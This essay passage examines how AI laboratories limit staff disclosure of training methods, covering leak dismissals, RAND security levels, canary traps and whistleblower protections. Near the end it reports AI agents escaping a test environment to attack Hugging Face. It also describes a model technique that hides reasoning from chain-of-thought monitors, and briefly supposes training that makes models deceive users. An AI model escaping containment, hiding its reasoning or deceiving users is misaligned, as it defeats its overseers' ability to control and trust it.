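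Even perfect records might not yield a single figure for the share of catch-up due to hints, because the ways followers catch up overlap. Suppose distillation alone would save a follower five months and a hint alone would save three. Together they save only six, because the distilled answers already reveal some of what the hint would. The hint's contribution is then three months if it is counted first, but one month if it is counted last.

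A study would also need a comparison group of similar laboratories that didn't hear the hint. Such a group hardly exists for public remarks, because a podcast reaches every follower on the same day. The interview often appears within weeks of the product, so a follower's later progress could come from hearing the interview or from using the model. Private remarks reach only some laboratories, but those laboratories are often close to the leader in other ways. They hire from it, work in the same city and have staff who trained at the same universities.

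Laboratories could resolve some cases from their own files. A dated message in which a researcher explains why a team is starting a project would show what prompted it, and OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes rumour is useful for that reason. But a follower that credits a rival's careless remark weakens its own claim to originality and warns the rival to be more careful.

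## Whether laboratories do, and can, control what their staff say

A laboratory can limit leaks by restricting what its staff may say or what they know. The leading laboratories do both, and some have dismissed people for sharing confidential information. But the publicly known cases are mostly about products, plans or safety, and none is clearly about how to train a model.

### The rules laboratories have

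OpenAI has published more of its rules than most of its rivals. Its Raising Concerns Policy, issued on 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct, alongside fraud and harassment. OpenAI asks staff to report possible misconduct by colleagues, anonymously if they prefer, and this would include a colleague explaining a secret training method to outsiders at a party.

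OpenAI also limits what its staff know. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had introduced "information tenting", which restricts discussion of a sensitive project to the people working on it. While o1 was in development under the code name Strawberry, team members had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared office space. If the policy worked, most OpenAI staff could not have explained o1's training to outsiders in the summer of 2024. According to the newspaper, OpenAI stepped up its security after DeepSeek's release in January 2025.

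Anthropic already had a similar practice in August 2023, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel that the company limited how many people knew about each of its "compute multipliers", techniques that get better results from the same computing power. His remark was itself a small informal disclosure, since rivals could learn from it that Anthropic had such techniques and thought them worth hiding.

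Outsiders know less about the other laboratories. Google DeepMind reviews papers and delays some of them, but no leading laboratory appears to have published its rules for interviews, conference talks or personal social media accounts. The host of the Sequoia podcast about o1 did acknowledge that there were limits on what the guests could say.

OpenAI's staff have had considerable freedom to post opinions, as posts by two of its safety researchers show. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes Mikita Balesni, who wrote on X on 10 September 2026 that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Tomek Korbak posted about being unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so. News broke three weeks later that OpenAI had dismissed both researchers.

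### Whom they have punished, and for what

The first well-known case was in April 2024, when OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later told Patel that his leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said the confidential part was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. That line might interest a competitor but wouldn't help anyone train a model.

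According to the blogger thezvi's summary of the interview in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner had also received an official warning for sending the board a memo about the need to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets from spies. He said the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

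In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a personal ranking of AI models for programming that put the unreleased Grok 3 below several of OpenAI's models. De Kraker said that xAI had told him to delete the post or lose his job, and that he had resigned instead. By his account, the company considered the existence of Grok 3 confidential, although Musk had been talking about it publicly for months.

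The same month, Meta confirmed to The Verge that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, and said it expected to dismiss more. Journalists had recently obtained details of unannounced products and of internal meetings, including what Mark Zuckerberg had told staff.

Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer at xAI, talked at length on the podcast Relentless about how the company worked and its plans for AI agents that would operate a computer as an office worker does. A few days later, in January 2026, he announced that he too had left xAI. He gave no reason, so the timing may be a coincidence.

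OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026 are the hardest to classify. The company said on 1 October that three people had mishandled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

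That July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the model library Hugging Face, and the company had asked METR for an independent audit. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Balesni and Korbak worked on OpenAI's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR as its reason for dismissing him, but had put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang, a program manager, said that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

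Balesni denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property, and wrote that the company had complained of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that all three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that contact with METR was part of the complaint. But OpenAI has published no details and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone passed on a method.

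| Date | What happened | Information at issue | Was it a training method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | OpenAI dismissed two researchers | A planning document, by Aschenbrenner's account; unknown in Izmailov's case | Not by Aschenbrenner's account |
| February 2025 | An xAI engineer resigned | An opinion of an unreleased model | No |
| February 2025 | Meta dismissed about 20 people | Probably product plans and internal meetings | No sign of it |
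| January 2026 | An xAI engineer left after a podcast | Company plans and working habits | Reason for leaving unknown |
| October 2026 | OpenAI dismissed three people | Disputed | Unknown |

Companies can punish press leaks more easily than careless talk about methods, because they can see from a newspaper article that somebody has talked, while a remark at a party leaves no trace. Lawsuits over methods usually depend on files. For example, xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, accusing him of copying documents before he left for OpenAI.

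Laboratories may also deal with careless technical disclosures privately, since publicly dismissing someone for revealing a method would confirm to rivals that the method was real. The public record would therefore look much the same whether such cases were common or rare.

### What stricter control would involve

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND describe five levels of security for algorithmic insights. Each level should stop a more capable attacker than the one below, and includes all the lower level's measures. The researchers don't recommend a level. They leave each laboratory to decide how much protection an insight is worth. These are the measures that most affect what people say:

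| Level | Attacker it should stop | Limits on speech | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Confidentiality agreements, to support technical controls | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Only those who need an insight hear about it; no sensitive insights in texts or personal email | Low, though it changes an open culture |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled staff, industrial spies | Formal compartments with codewords and their own confidentiality agreements | Noticeable, but familiar to defence contractors |
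| 4 | Leading state-backed groups | Review of media appearances, publications and social media; planted false details; advance approval of foreign travel | Changes how the whole organisation works |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No discussion outside secure areas; some travel forbidden | Severe, and may require government help |

RAND's researchers illustrate the levels with an invented employee, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data. If the company has no security measures, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the recipe team's leader, who sends a summary of how data affects the recipe's efficiency but leaves out the recipe itself.

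At level 3, the recipe's compartment has a codeword, and a researcher cleared for that compartment writes the summary and sends it through a monitored channel. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies the recipient. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and staff deliver the summary on a storage device under a two-person rule.

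With no protection, Chen could describe the whole recipe to friends at dinner. From level 2 upwards, Chen could pass on only the summary, which would still reveal that the laboratory has an unusually efficient recipe and how that recipe responds to different data. Much of the protection against careless talk therefore comes at level 2, where the cost is low. The higher levels do more against deliberate theft.

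The levels fit public talk less well, because RAND ranks them by the strength of the attacker. A review of media appearances comes only at level 4, together with defences against foreign intelligence agencies, although any competitor can listen to a podcast. A laboratory could meet every requirement of level 3, including spot checks of employees' workspaces, and still leave researchers to judge for themselves what to say on air. Reviewing a script also costs less than other level 4 measures, such as soundproofed rooms. Laboratories can adopt one measure from a level without the others, as DeepMind apparently has with its publication review.

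### Planted false details

One of the level 4 measures is the canary trap, in which a laboratory gives different people slightly different versions of a secret and waits to see which version leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest altering training recipes, parameter settings or internal documents.

A laboratory could trace leaks by giving people copies of a training recipe that differ in details that hardly matter. Suppose the recipe gradually raises the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, over the first 2,000 steps. One team's copy could say 1,900 and another's 2,100. If 2,100 appears in a rival's code, the leak probably came from the second team. With ten such details in two versions each, the laboratory could make a different copy for each of 1,024 people.

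Musk has described using the same trick at Tesla. The company sent staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences, in a different pattern for each recipient. When an email leaked, the company identified the leaker from the spacing.

Canary traps work less well on conversation, because differences in the spacing between sentences are lost in speech. A speaker is also likely to round 2,100 to "about two thousand", or to say only that the team gave up on process reward models. To plant a trap in a remark as general as the last one, the laboratory would have to mislead some of its own researchers about which methods work. Even a false number could spoil a training run if the number mattered and an engineer relied on it.

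### Where the experts disagreed

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed on the measures at levels 1 and 2, and on the need for compartments. Measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or culture were highly controversial. Both those who wanted strong security and those who worried about the expense generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular laboratory's insights was worth the disruption.

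Whether compartments protect a laboratory's lead depends on how much they slow its research and how many leaks they prevent, and no laboratory seems to have published either figure. If they slow research by 10%, the laboratory loses 1.2 months of progress a year. In the earlier search model, a reliable hint saved 3.3 months for a follower that could test only one method at a time, so compartments would protect the lead against that follower if they prevented at least one such leak every two years and nine months. A follower that could test two methods at once saved only 1.1 months, so compartments would have to prevent more than one such leak a year.

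Losing useful conversations could cause the slowdown. In the same model, a compartment that prevented two teams from comparing their failed tests would delay each team by a month and a half. RAND's researchers see this as a particular difficulty at level 5, where staff in the most secret compartments can't work in any other, because AI research often requires people to combine insights from several areas.

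### What control can't reach

Reviewers can remove a number from a conference slide, but they can't listen to everything staff say in private. At level 5, staff may not discuss insights in any uncontrolled space, even in personal conversations. A laboratory would find this very hard to enforce among people who live and socialise with competitors' staff. The level 4 measures already include monitoring the content of staff communications, flagging unusual meetings and requiring some employees to disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. Many researchers would presumably rather work elsewhere than accept such measures.

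Reducing the number of people who know a secret is more practical than policing their conversations. If 1,000 people know a secret, and each has a one in a thousand chance of letting it slip in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If only 50 people know, it falls to 5%. This assumes that people slip independently and that one slip is enough to reveal the secret. Limiting who knows works better for the details of a method than for the general idea, which more of the staff need to know.

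Declining to comment can also reveal information. Suppose a journalist asks a laboratory about a rumour that is as likely to be true as false. The laboratory denies 80% of false rumours, never denies a true one, and otherwise declines to comment. If it declines to comment, the chance that the rumour is true rises from 50% to 83%. The laboratory could avoid this by never commenting on rumours, but then it couldn't deny false ones, such as the wilder claims about GPT-4 that Sam Altman dismissed.

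A sudden stop in publications can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. The same kind of secrecy had kept Fermi's graphite measurements from the Germans. An AI laboratory that stops publishing on one subject but continues on others gives its rivals a similar clue.

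Speech rules also do little to restrain laboratory leaders, who talk to recruit staff and raise money. They decide what is confidential, so a disclosure they choose to make is unlikely to count as unauthorized. Musk could discuss Grok 3 in public when De Kraker, by his own account, wasn't supposed to acknowledge it. Amodei's comment about compute multipliers and Mark Chen's post about DeepSeek also came from senior people, so a policy that prevented every unauthorized disclosure would probably have allowed both.

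### The case against tighter control

Rules meant to limit disclosure of training methods can easily extend to research that outsiders need. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on policy, also cited limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving in October 2024.

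Findings about risk are often worth sharing even with competitors. If one laboratory discovers that a common training method makes models deceive their users, every other laboratory that uses the method has the same problem. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques clearly good for similar reasons. But a company's own reviewer may see only that publishing the finding would embarrass the company or help a rival.

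OpenAI's exit agreements did much more than protect its methods. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison (2024) quotes, reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars. Within days Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former staff that it would not take away their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

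In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories offered few details. They may have had little to reveal, or the agreements may have stopped them from saying more.

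The signatories, whose letter VentureBeat reprinted, wanted companies to allow criticism as long as staff protected trade secrets, and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They thought employees should be free to publish confidential information about risks only if those routes had failed, and they did not ask for permission to disclose methods.

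Staff now have more protection, though how much depends on whom they tell. OpenAI's January 2026 policy lets them report concerns to an outside authority, such as Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission or California's attorney general, without telling the company first. A non-profit evaluator like METR isn't a public authority, so employees probably need OpenAI's permission to speak to it. In the European Union, the law may also protect disclosure to the press or campaign groups, for instance when there is imminent danger to the public.

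OpenAI has published the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier AI company, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers. But AIWI warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable. As of January 2026, Congress had not passed a proposed federal law to protect AI whistleblowers, and xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published whistleblowing policies.

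### Separating warnings from methods

People who want tighter control reply that staff can warn about a danger without explaining how a model works. Citing national security, OpenAI (2026) said when it announced its policy that it still treats raising concerns differently from revealing trade secrets, which current and former staff may do only in legally protected reports. The distinction is often easy to apply. For example, an employee can report that a company skipped a required safety test without mentioning how it trained the model.

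But sometimes the method itself is dangerous. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, the technique was recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before writing the next word fragment, so it can do more of its reasoning without putting it into words.

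Academic researchers had published a version of recurrent depth in 2025, so rivals learned from the report which published idea the leading laboratory had reportedly made work. Safety researchers learned from it that Astra might be harder to monitor, because reading a model's chain of thought is one way to catch it misbehaving. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company was committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had also co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change.

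OpenAI could have published a measurement of how much of Astra's reasoning appeared in its text without giving the cause. Specialists would still have suspected recurrent depth, since few known techniques have that effect. Or it could have explained the technique in confidence to an outside evaluator, who would publish only a judgement of the risk. That would keep the method from rivals, provided the laboratory didn't control the evaluator's conclusions.

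Confidential evaluation depends on staff feeling able to speak to the evaluator. Forlini reported that the three people OpenAI had dismissed denied telling The Information about Astra in a letter published on 8 October. They also worried that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. But it hasn't said publicly what they disclosed, so their former colleagues may now tell evaluators less than the rules allow.
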